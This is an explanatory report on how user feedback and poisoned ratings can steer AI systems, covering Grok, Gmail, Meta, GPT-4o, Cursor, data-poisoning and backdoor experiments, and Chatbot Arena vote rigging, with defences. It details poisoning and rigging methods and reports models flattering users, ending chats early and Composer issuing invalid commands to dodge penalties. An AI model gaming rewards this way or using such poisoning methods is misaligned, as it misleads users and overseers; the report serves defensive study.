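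It's much harder to say how much of this was due to users. The reports don't show that the people who called Grok "woke" had coordinated, and Musk already agreed with them. WUSF (2025) describes another case, in which Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns. His displeasure seems to have been enough to change the answer without any campaign.

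Users who opposed a shift to the right had less success. Fortune (2025) reported that in early July some complained that Grok was tilting to the right again, after xAI instructed it to assume that media sources were biased. On July 11, xAI was still instructing Grok not to "blindly trust" the mainstream media, and Grok's answers moved further right.

Users got Grok changed without Musk's involvement at least once. In February 2025 several of them read its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added it without approval, that the company removed it as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved (Fortune). The users had specific evidence that anyone could check, but only because xAI had made the prompt public. The instruction was also embarrassing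 for a company that advertised its chatbot as truth-seeking.

Musk's views could also affect Grok without anyone at xAI writing them into the prompt. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that a later version looked up what Musk thought before answering controversial questions, though its published instructions included no such direction. The programmer Simon Willison thought the most likely explanation was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI.

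Grok is therefore weak evidence that organised users can take control of a chatbot, and better evidence that an owner can decide which complaints to act on. Complaints may have drawn Musk's attention to particular answers, but one user's objection could change what Grok told everyone only because Musk agreed with it. A safeguard that looked for fake accounts or coordinated ratings would not have detected any of this.

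### Campaigns that nobody hears about

These cases can't show how often campaigns work. Reporters found them because people protested loudly, told their stories or attracted the attention of a famous owner. If a few hundred people marked down a chatbot's answers for a month and nothing happened, nobody outside the company would know, and the company might not know either. Successful campaigns can stay hidden too, since a homeowner whose fake crash reports diverted traffic would have had good reason not to tell a reporter.

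It is also unclear what the companies would have done without the campaigns. Traffic on Connor's street began to fall when the road repair ended, though it stayed at three or four times its old level. If Connor had started his false reports that week, they would have seemed to work. OpenAI might have made GPT-5 friendlier without a protest. Some of the early complaints were about a fault it would have fixed anyway. The system that chose between versions of GPT-5 had broken down for part of the launch, which Altman said made the model seem "way dumber". Musk had his own reasons for wanting Grok to change.

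OpenAI's statement that feedback "directly shaped" its later models is the most explicit claim of influence in the three cases. The claim may well be true, but OpenAI made it while retiring a model that users were urging it to keep, so it had an obvious reason to say it had listened. Comparing GPT-5.1 with a plan for it written before the protests would show what the protests changed, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't include such a plan.

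## Measurements from deployed systems that learn from their users

Companies hold their users' ratings, so they can see campaigns that reporters never hear about. Google has reported repeated attacks on its spam filter, while Meta, OpenAI and the coding company Cursor have described what happened when they trained models on their users' reactions. Outsiders can't check most of these reports, but several describe failures that the companies had no obvious reason to invent.

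### Spammers and the Gmail filter

Gmail's users can correct its spam filter by marking a message as spam or "not spam". If Google trains the filter on these corrections, a spammer who controls enough accounts can send spam to them and mark it as "not spam", in the hope that the filter will start letting similar messages through to everyone.

Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview of Google's work against abuse, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as not spam. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein didn't say how many accounts or reports were involved, or whether any attempt changed the filter. But the attempts show that groups with money at stake will keep up a campaign for longer than the people who baited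 Microsoft's chatbot Tay for an afternoon.

Bursztein recommended limiting how much of the training data a small group of users or internet addresses can supply. A developer can cap the number of examples from each user or give each further report from the same user less weight. Suppose a user's first report counts fully, the second a half, the third a third, and so on. A hundred reports from one account then count about as much as single reports from five accounts. Spammers can respond by getting more accounts, and Bursztein noted that limits on how often one account can act had helped create a black market in accounts and addresses.

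Developers can also run the old and new versions of a filter on the same traffic and measure how often they disagree. Frequent disagreement is a reason to investigate, but either a campaign or a genuine correction can cause it. A fixed test set, which Bursztein called a golden dataset, helps to distinguish them. It contains known attacks and ordinary messages, and a new filter has to sort them correctly before Google releases it. The test should show if a campaign has taught the filter to accept a familiar kind of spam, but it won't detect this for kinds that nobody has added to the set.

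Groups can also use feedback to get other people punished. In 2017, users of 4chan, the message board where people had organised against Tay, left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Google and Apple stores. Bursztein advised companies never to let feedback lead directly to a penalty, but to check first whether the reports are authentic and look at other evidence. Companies also shouldn't assume that whoever benefits from fake approval paid for it, because attackers sometimes try to get innocent people penalised by adding fake likes to their posts.

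These safeguards suit a spam filter better than a chatbot. Google can compare a disputed email with the sender's reputation and the outputs of its other classifiers. If users disagree about whether a chatbot should be warmer, a developer has no such evidence, and a fixed test set would only reflect what the developer already preferred.

In February 2026, Google reported that it had blocked 160 million spam ratings and reviews on Google Play during 2025, including ones meant to raise or lower an app's score. It also said that it had prevented an average drop of half a star for apps targeted with mass negative reviews. The total covers only what Google caught, and it doesn't separate organised groups from lone spammers or show how many sincere reviews the filters blocked by mistake. Still, people tried to distort ratings on a very large scale, even though an app's star rating is far easier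 to replace with other information than a model's training data is.

### What a thousand hearts can do

Meta's users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so 100 people giving ten each could match all the hearts on a million messages. They would have much less influence over a training set as large as Meta's. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million conversations and oversampled those with hearts so that they made up 10% of the set. At the usual rate, those 100,000 hearts would have come from about 100 million messages, unless the team used some of them more than once. The group's 1,000 hearts would then be about 1% of the hearts. Their share is this small because the hearts are collected from so many more messages. Taking a random sample wouldn't reduce it further, since that would remove honest hearts and the group's hearts in the same proportion.

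But the group could concentrate on one subject, such as rental deposits. If one message in 100,000 is about deposits, a hundred million messages would include 1,000 about them, and at the average rate these would receive one heart. If the group asked another 1,000 questions about deposits and gave a heart to every answer that took the landlord's side, nearly all the approval on that subject would come from the group.

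A limit of one heart per account would cut the group's 1,000 hearts to 100, but Han and colleagues describe no such limit. For Meta's social chatbots, Nie and colleagues removed near-identical prompts and allowed no single chatbot character to supply more than 3% of the conversations. They did this to keep the data varied, but it would also make it harder for a group to flood the training set with one question. Unfortunately, it would have the same effect on a thousand tenants who had each asked that question independently.

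Developers can also reduce a group's influence by training on several rewards at once. Han and colleagues trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight given to the predicted chance of a heart. All three used the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3). The researchers scored both qualities with reward models trained on expert annotators' judgements. They randomly assigned users to the versions and compared about a million prompts for each.

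| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety test | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The assistant received 9.7% more hearts with the lower weight and 28% more with the higher one, but it became less helpful and slightly less safe. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when the assistant is right to refuse, so the reward model sometimes gave good refusals lower scores.

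Users also tend to give hearts as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version with the highest weight began to overuse phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still writing. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one that wasn't. Presumably none of the users who gave hearts wanted the assistant to try to end their conversations early.

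Suppose a developer adds up the weighted scores for each answer. If a group raises an answer's heart score by 0.5, this adds 0.05 to the total at a weight of 0.1, and a drop of about 0.07 in the helpfulness score cancels it. At a weight of 0.3, it takes a drop of about 0.21. The other rewards limit the group's influence only if they count against what the group wants. If a group wants the assistant to recommend one of two equally good brands of paint, the helpfulness and safety scores will be the same for both, and hearts will decide between them even at a low weight.

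Meta's method probably gave less protection than this example suggests, because the team used a separate set of prompts for each reward. Han and colleagues suggest that a future version could reward hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness. This would stop a group from making a plainly unhelpful answer more common, but it wouldn't settle the choice of paint.

Han and colleagues describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial. They tried filtering out conversations in which users rewarded unsafe behaviour, but filtering made little difference, so they left adversarial examples in the training data and relied on the safety reward instead. They don't say how many adversarial examples there were or whether any came from an organised group.

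The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for tone or style. A landlords' association would therefore have trouble using hearts to change the assistant's answers about deposit law, and tenants' hearts would do little to defend the correct answer.

A group might find it easier to influence the test that compares versions. Since each version answered about a million prompts, the 9.7% increase amounts to roughly 97 extra hearts. Ten people using the same version could have produced that increase by giving ten hearts each. The researchers' 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts, but they calculated it as if each prompt were independent, so the true uncertainty would be greater if a few enthusiasts gave many hearts each. One person with many accounts could get around random assignment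 by giving hearts only in the more cheerful version. A developer could make this harder by counting how many people gave hearts instead of how many hearts they gave.

### Sincere ratings that misled developers

OpenAI's GPT-4o became more flattering after an update in April 2025, without any organised effort by users. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

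OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used, but invented numbers can show how this happens. Suppose an honest answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, but three points lower on the thumbs signal. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.2 higher overall. Changing the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, though the scores on each signal stay the same.

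OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report testing the same update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings probably contributed to the flattery, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests and let a small number of users try the new version. The test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like it. A few expert testers on its staff said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none had specifically looked for flattery, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' vague impression and released the version, which it later called "the wrong call".

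The choice was easier to defend at the time than it looks now, since a company that overrules its users whenever its staff feel uneasy will often be wrong too. But the trial was not an independent check. OpenAI compared versions partly by their thumbs ratings and had just trained the new version partly on such ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24 and finished it the next day. Staff watched early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday could see that the model wasn't behaving as they wanted. They changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. User feedback may therefore have helped reveal the problem as well as cause it. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to treat faults in a model's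 behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even when trial users liked the model.

The protections recommended for Gmail would not have been enough to prevent the fault in OpenAI's model. As far as anyone knows, no small group had supplied too much of the data, so a limit on each user would have left the ratings much as they were. OpenAI compared the old and new versions and had fixed tests, but the fault improved the new version's results in the comparison, and the tests didn't cover it.

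Nie and colleagues found similar problems at Meta. Users often gave a thumbs-up to a chatbot's final answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so a reward model trained on these ratings scored long answers above useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when they and the chatbot were exchanging thanks and good wishes, so the reward model learned to score flattery highly. And because people rated romantic role-play and requests for images at different rates, the model could predict ratings from the kind of conversation rather than the quality of the answer. The team decided that models of user signals were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning and used them only to help rank candidate answers.

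Nie and colleagues also trained one version too hard against their main reward model. Its answers beat the previous version's 70.7% of the time in scores based on user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time in scores based on internal traffic. In the live test, engagement with the chatbots fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two scores as a warning, along with any win rate above 65%. Such a gap might also reveal a campaign, because outsiders can't easily influence data that Meta collects internally. It would be less useful if the campaign concerned a subject that the internal data barely covered.

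People can also approve of answers that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might leave users with false beliefs or make moral judgements and personal decisions for them. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which risked distorting a user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-ups at a higher rate than average.

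Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up for the draft would have recorded how the user felt before sending it. Sharma and colleagues can't show that the ratings caused the behaviour, and they note that some people may want to defer to an AI system. Even so, a developer who checks only whether ratings are sincere would accept all such ratings.

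### A new version every five hours

OpenAI took about three days to recognise the flattery and start correcting it. In that time, Cursor could have released more than a dozen new versions of its coding model at the pace it described in March 2026.

Cursor began with Tab, a system that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Programmers press the Tab key to accept a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and nothing if the model stays silent. If the chance that a programmer accepts is $p$, the average reward for making a suggestion is:

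$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does better by making a suggestion only when the programmer is more than 25% likely to accept it. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, they accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss. Each round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

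Cursor then used a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (pieces of text or code) from live use, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs automated tests and releases the new version if there are no significant regressions. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

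The same training produced two faults. One was that Composer, which uses software tools to read files and run commands, learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded examples containing an invalid command, so the model avoided the penalty it would have received for a failed attempt. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because its reward depended partly on the code it wrote and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some of those questions would have seemed considerate. Cursor's staff noticed the problem because they were monitoring how often Composer edited code, and they changed the reward before that rate fell further. In both cases, engineers made a mistake in how they turned users' behaviour into a score, and honest users could have supplied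 all of the data.

At this speed, staff can't spend long with each version. A seven-day A/B test like Meta's would last longer than 33 five-hour cycles. Most decisions have to rest on automated tests, which, like Gmail's fixed test set, can miss a fault nobody thought to test for.

Small losses can also add up. Suppose each new version is 0.3% worse than the last at warning users about insecure code, and the tests raise an alarm only when performance drops by 1% between versions. After 33 versions, the model would be about 9% worse without setting off an alarm. A developer could catch this by also comparing each version with one from a month earlier. Someone would still have to decide whether the difference was a fault or an improvement users had wanted.

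Fast updates have advantages for users. Cursor can replace a bad new version the same day, and it trains mostly on feedback about the version people are using now. People who report a fault could also see it corrected much sooner than users of a chatbot that changes every few months.

A group trying to influence the model would get results sooner too, and could change its approach if the first attempt failed. Bursztein advised developers to give people testing a system's defences as little information as possible, and to delay it, which is harder with rapid releases. Cursor has some protection because its signal is noisy and it needs large batches of data to make progress, so a few dozen people might struggle to see any effect from their efforts. It also measures whether edits stay in a user's code, which takes more work to fake than a thumbs-up. Jackson and colleagues don't discuss organised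 feedback, so it's unclear whether Cursor designed these features with campaigns in mind.

### Who gives feedback

Cursor can learn from almost everyone who uses its product, but chatbots get ratings only from users who choose to give them. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed ChatGPT users about giving feedback in May 2023. Of their 526 respondents, 76% had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, 63% had compared a new answer with the one it replaced, and 29% had written a comment. The researchers used a screening question about feedback to recruit some respondents, so we can't use these figures to estimate how common feedback is. The figures are also consistent with the 0.1% of messages that received hearts at Meta, since someone who has rated one answer may have left thousands of others unrated.

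More than three quarters of the respondents were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. People who had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments, although the association was weak. Many of these early users were unusually interested in the technology, so people who rate chatbots now may differ from them.

The 152 people who wrote to OpenAI mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on their own use of the product, report technical faults or suggest features. Expressing a social or ethical concern was the least common listed motive. A developer who looked only at the volume of comments might conclude that users cared little about bias or harm, but the people most affected might not use the product or might not think to object through the comment box.

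Among the 78 respondents who had not given feedback through ChatGPT, the most common reason was not knowing they could. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a study carried out with eBay, examined feedback tools in 32 AI products and found that many were hard to find or used unclear terms. A tenants' union that shows its members where to click may therefore make the ratings more representative, though it also makes them less independent. If the developer filtered out the union's ratings because they arrived together, the remaining ratings would come from people who already knew how to give feedback.

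About a fifth of Cooper and Zafiroglu's respondents had also shared feedback elsewhere, most often on Twitter. There, people can read each other's complaints and discover that they share a problem, which ChatGPT's feedback buttons don't allow. Developers can read those complaints too, but they know even less about who is behind the accounts.

### The missing count

No chatbot developer appears to have published a count of organised attempts to manipulate its ratings. The nearest equivalents are Google's figures for spam and app reviews.

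This silence could mean that campaigns are rare, that developers don't detect them, or that developers prefer not to discuss them. Companies have a good reason to keep their detection methods secret, since a group that knows the methods can evade them. They could still publish the number of suspected campaigns, the share of ratings involved and whether any of those ratings were used to train a released model. They would also need to estimate how many honest ratings they had discarded, because a company could inflate its count by treating every cluster of complaints as an attack.

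Even a careful count would include only campaigns that a developer had noticed. Researchers have had to plant false feedback themselves to find out how much of it is needed to change a model.

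## Controlled experiments: how little feedback it takes

In laboratory tests, researchers have changed the answers of small language models with as few as a hundred pieces of poisoned feedback, which is feedback meant to make the updated system do something its developer would not want. They mix it with ordinary feedback, train a model on the mixture and test how its answers change. The share of the training data an attacker needed has ranged from a tiny fraction to half, depending on the experiment. Much of the difference seems to come from whether the attacker can write the training examples or only rate them, and from how much honest feedback there is on the same subject.

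### An attacker who can only rate answers

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated an attacker with no more power than an ordinary customer. The attacker could write questions and give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the model wrote every answer, so the attacker could approve a false statement only if the model made it. The researchers therefore asked questions that led the model to make a chosen false statement some of the time, and approved the statement when it appeared.

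The MIT team worked mainly with Zephyr-7B-beta, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and checked the results on a second model of similar size. In the standard experiment they trained the model on 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer and adjusts the language model without a reward model.

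One false claim was that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle. In multiple-choice tests with two options per question, the model originally chose claims like this 5% of the time. After training on the poisoned ratings, it chose them 51% of the time with one version of the attack and 65% with another. A model that guessed would choose them about 50% of the time. This is a large change for 200 ratings, which one person could give in an evening, but the model was far from consistent in choosing the false claims.

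A smaller share of poisoned feedback also had an effect. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose false financial news 73% of the time, roughly double the baseline of 34%. The invented headlines included ones about an emergency rise in US interest rates and a sudden jump in unemployment.

A general test of the model's abilities would probably not have revealed the problem. When the researchers inserted false answers directly into the training data, the model's score on a short test of general knowledge fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. A developer would have needed a test about the particular animal or headline to find the problem.

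### Choosing a false answer and writing one

The attack on facts was much weaker on open questions, which are what people usually ask chatbots. False facts barely appeared in the model's written answers until the researchers poisoned half of 10,000 training examples, and even then only 16% of answers contained them. When the researchers instead inserted the false answers directly, poisoning 200 of 2,000 examples put them in 93% of open-ended answers. Restricting the attacker to ratings therefore protected considerably against false facts.

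It gave much less protection against insecure code. At the standard setting of 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's answers contained code that skipped checking whether a website was genuine. The model had probably seen this shortcut many times, since programmers often use it in tests, so the ratings only had to make an existing habit more common. Without poisoned ratings, the model had little tendency to state a false fact. If this explanation is right, poisoned ratings are most dangerous where a model already has a bad habit that some users might like.

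Hillel and colleagues also repeated the attack with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The attack's success rate was at most 11%. They call the results comparable to those with KTO, but the effect was much smaller.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also reports limited success with DPO, even though the attacker in that experiment could write the examples. Poisoned pairs made up 10% of the data and encouraged a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. The attack succeeded 30% of the time on one model and 7% on another. The models learned to prefer the attacker's answers in the training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to the text they generated.

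DPO can produce this gap because it trains a model on the difference between two answers. Suppose a model would write the honest answer once in 1,000 attempts and the attacker's answer once in 100,000. Training could make the attacker's answer the more likely of the two by reducing the honest answer to once in a million attempts. The model would then choose the attacker's answer in a two-option test, but write it no more often than before. Most of its written answers would be other wordings of the truth, or something else.

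All these figures are uncertain because Hillel and colleagues tested only two invented animals, four false headlines and one kind of insecure code. The difference between 16% and 60% could partly reflect those particular choices. A language model graded the open-ended answers, although the researchers agreed with its grades in every case they checked by hand.

### Attackers who can write the examples

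Earlier experiments gave the attacker more power. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) let an attacker add whole comparisons to the training data, including both answers and the verdict on which was better. The attacker aimed to make a model mention a company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. A marketing team might want to do the same for its own brand.

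The researchers added 2,000 poisoned comparisons to a public dataset of about 44,000. In 22% of cases, a reward model trained on the original data preferred the attacker's kind of answer to the one people had chosen. After poisoning, this rose to 88%. But both reward models agreed with people on about 72% of ordinary comparisons, so the usual accuracy check would have missed the change. In a larger dataset built from votes on Reddit, poisoned comparisons equal to 1% of the total raised the preference for the attacker's kind of answer from 65% to 90%.

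The team then had a language model write 32 answers to each question, and trained it on the answer that the reward model scored highest. In most experiments, one round of this training at least doubled how often the model wrote the kind of answer the attacker wanted. The attack was less effective when the language model and the reward model were trained on different data, presumably because a language model that had never seen the planted answers rarely wrote one for the reward model to select. An attacker who can only rate answers has the same difficulty.

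Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, studied an attacker who reverses existing verdicts, so that harmful answers count as better than harmless ones. They trained models with DPO on about 42,500 comparisons. In one set of tests, the attacker also added a trigger, a word or phrase that later switches on the bad behaviour. Researchers call such hidden behaviour a backdoor, because the model seems normal until someone uses the trigger.

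With a trigger, reversing a selected 0.5% of the comparisons, or about 212, could do as much damage as reversing a random 4%. After five passes through the data, one model's answers scored 3.42 on a five-point scale of harmfulness with the selected reversals and 3.43 with the random ones. To select the comparisons, however, the attacker first had to train a clean copy of the model and use it to find the most influential ones. These differed between models, and one of the three tested had almost none in common with the other two. Someone with access only to a chatbot's website would find this selection very difficult.

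Without a trigger, the attacker needed far more data. Reversing a carefully chosen 25% of the comparisons had about the same effect as reversing 50% at random. An organised group trying to make a chatbot more harmful for everyone would therefore have needed a large share of the feedback, even in a setting that favoured the attacker.

### A share of the data or a number of examples

Developers might hope that a large amount of ordinary feedback will cancel a small amount of poisoned feedback, an effect researchers call dilution. This would help protect a large product if an attacker had to poison 10% of the data, because a training set of a million conversations would require 100,000 poisoned ones. But if 200 were enough regardless of the total, adding more ordinary conversations would offer no protection.

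Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training text. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the planted documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

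The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned existing models, which is closer to training on feedback. They taught a model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success, which depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

But the order of training can matter. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and the backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text alone. They didn't test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

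A group may need more than 250 ratings to change a chatbot's answers. Souly and colleagues' attacker wrote complete examples, rather than rating answers, and used a trigger. If nobody else uses the trigger, ordinary data contains nothing to contradict the attacker, however much of it there is. But if a landlords' association rates answers about deposits, thousands of tenants may be rating answers to the same questions, and the association would have to outweigh them.

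This explanation also fits the attacks on preference data. Hillel and colleagues used general feedback as their clean data, which presumably contained little or nothing about an imaginary animal. Baumgärtner and colleagues' attacker could promote a brand that few of the original comparisons mentioned. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments, an attacker without a trigger had to overcome thousands of direct judgements that harmless answers were better, and needed to poison at least a quarter of the data. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible reading. A direct test would keep the number of poisoned ratings fixed and vary the number of honest ratings on the same subject.

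If it is right, an AI system's answers are easiest to influence on subjects where few people rate them. This would help both a landlords' association planting a false rule about one town and tenants in a small country correcting a mistake about their law.

Mathematical work also leaves open how much feedback it takes to steer a system. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds comparisons may need many of them, and a newer method that reverses a small, carefully selected set of comparisons.

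### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Clean data can help an attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that some poisoned examples had little effect by themselves but created a backdoor when combined with clean examples of the same kind.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on 600 exchanges in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and the assistant gave a name that had gone out of use since the 19th century. They then asked the model general questions. When the question came from Michael, only about 8% of the model's answers were written as though it were living in the 19th century. The researchers then added 20,000 exchanges in which James or Alice asked for a bird and got a name still in use. This raised the rate to about 72% for Michael, while it stayed low for other names.

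In the poisoned exchanges, Michael's name and a question about birds always appeared together, so either could have been the cue for old-fashioned language. The clean exchanges included bird questions without old-fashioned answers, which left Michael's name as the best explanation.

Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple statistical model. If $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n_c$ the number of clean ones, the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is:

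$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constants $a$ and $c$ reflect how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. The researchers chose $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$ for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $L$ is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises $L$ to 0.76, while the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. With only 100 poisoned examples, the same-task clean examples raise $L$ only to 0.06.

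Another experiment produced similar figures. Its poisoned examples were lists of numbers from a model told to answer in German, and they contained no German words. A model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German, but after the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time. About 500 poisoned lists were enough when there were 100,000 clean ones. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names or replaced all the clean lists with general instructions.

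These experiments used small models, and none of the poisoned data came from user ratings, so the results don't establish that honest feedback strengthens real campaigns. But if a group's feedback always mentioned one town or product, honest feedback about others might similarly teach the model to confine the group's false claim to that town or product, where general tests would be unlikely to find it. Contrasting feedback about different places could also help a model learn a true local rule, such as a deposit law that applies in only one country.

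A developer who tests a suspicious batch of feedback by training a model on that batch alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless. To find this kind of backdoor, the developer would have to test the batch together with the rest of the data and know or guess the trigger.

### Safeguards missing from the experiments

In Hillel and colleagues' standard experiment, all 200 poisoned ratings entered the training data. A commercial developer might filter some of them out, and the researchers acknowledge that companies may already have filters that would stop the attack. A filter could look for unusual questions that steer a model towards a particular statement. The researchers reported the weakness to major developers but have no access to their training systems.

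The experiment also had no limits on accounts. Limits like those Bursztein recommended for Gmail would make the attack much harder for one person, but 200 people who gave one rating each would keep their full influence.

The experiments also lacked the mix of reward signals that OpenAI and Meta have used. A security test could outweigh a few hundred thumbs-ups for insecure code. A test that checked only whether the code ran might not help, because insecure code often runs well.

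Some training replaces ratings with a fixed rule that scores each answer automatically, for example by checking the solution to a problem. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that such training has no outside preferences to poison. This kind of scoring works only for tasks with checkable answers.

How ratings are used to train a new model could also affect what a group can achieve. KTO trains directly on the text that users approved, so their ratings can change what the model states as fact without first passing through a separate model of what users like. Meta's model of heart reactions was one such separate model, and it was poor at distinguishing true text from false.

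It's also uncertain how the results apply to larger models. Hillel and colleagues tried their questions on GPT-5 to check that a stronger model would produce the false statements they wanted to rate, but they didn't train it. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that size alone offers little protection, at least against an attacker who can write the data. Testing a large model with real user ratings and commercial safeguards would require a developer's cooperation.

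### Rigging a public ranking

Groups can also use votes to influence which models people choose. Chatbot Arena is a website where users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns these votes into a public ranking of models. People consult the ranking when choosing a model, and a high place brings publicity, so developers have a reason to care about it even if they never train on the votes.

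In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. They added rigged votes to a copy of the records to avoid distorting the real ranking. They had warned Chatbot Arena in September 2024.

An attacker who voted for one model whenever it appeared would raise its rank slowly, because the site had more than 190 models and each appeared in only about 1% of contests. Earlier research had found that an attacker would need to go through more than 10,000 contests to raise a low-ranked model by one place, and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one.

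Min and colleagues found that voting strategically in every contest, including those without the model being promoted, was much more efficient. Chatbot Arena scores models with the same formula that a standard reward model uses, so each model's score depends on the strength of its opponents. An attacker who wants to promote model A can vote for model B, which A has often beaten, when B faces other models. This raises B's score, which makes A's past wins over B count for more and raises A's score too. The attacker can also vote against the model ranked just above A.

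With this method, a few hundred votes could improve a model's rank. With 20,000 rigged votes, just over 1% of the total, models rose about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in contests involving the chosen model. In one test, the chosen model rose at least five places without appearing in any of the new contests.

The researchers obtained these gains by assuming that the attacker knew which models were competing. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, they trained a program that correctly recognised models from their answers almost 80% of the time. Using this program, the attacker raised models by an average of five places with access to the full voting records, and three with only the public scores.

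When the researchers added 100,000 honest votes from other users, the gain from the rigged votes fell by only about one place. The honest votes covered all the models and mostly agreed with the existing ranking, while the attacker chose every vote to help the same model.

Min and colleagues also tested several defences. Temporarily blocking people who repeatedly gave the same response removed 80% of the gain from a simple attack, in which the attacker abstained from every contest that didn't involve the chosen model. A statistical test for unusual voting caught some of the more sophisticated attacks. But when attackers cast about 20% of their votes normally, the test caught only 20% of them, and they lost less than 15% of their gain.

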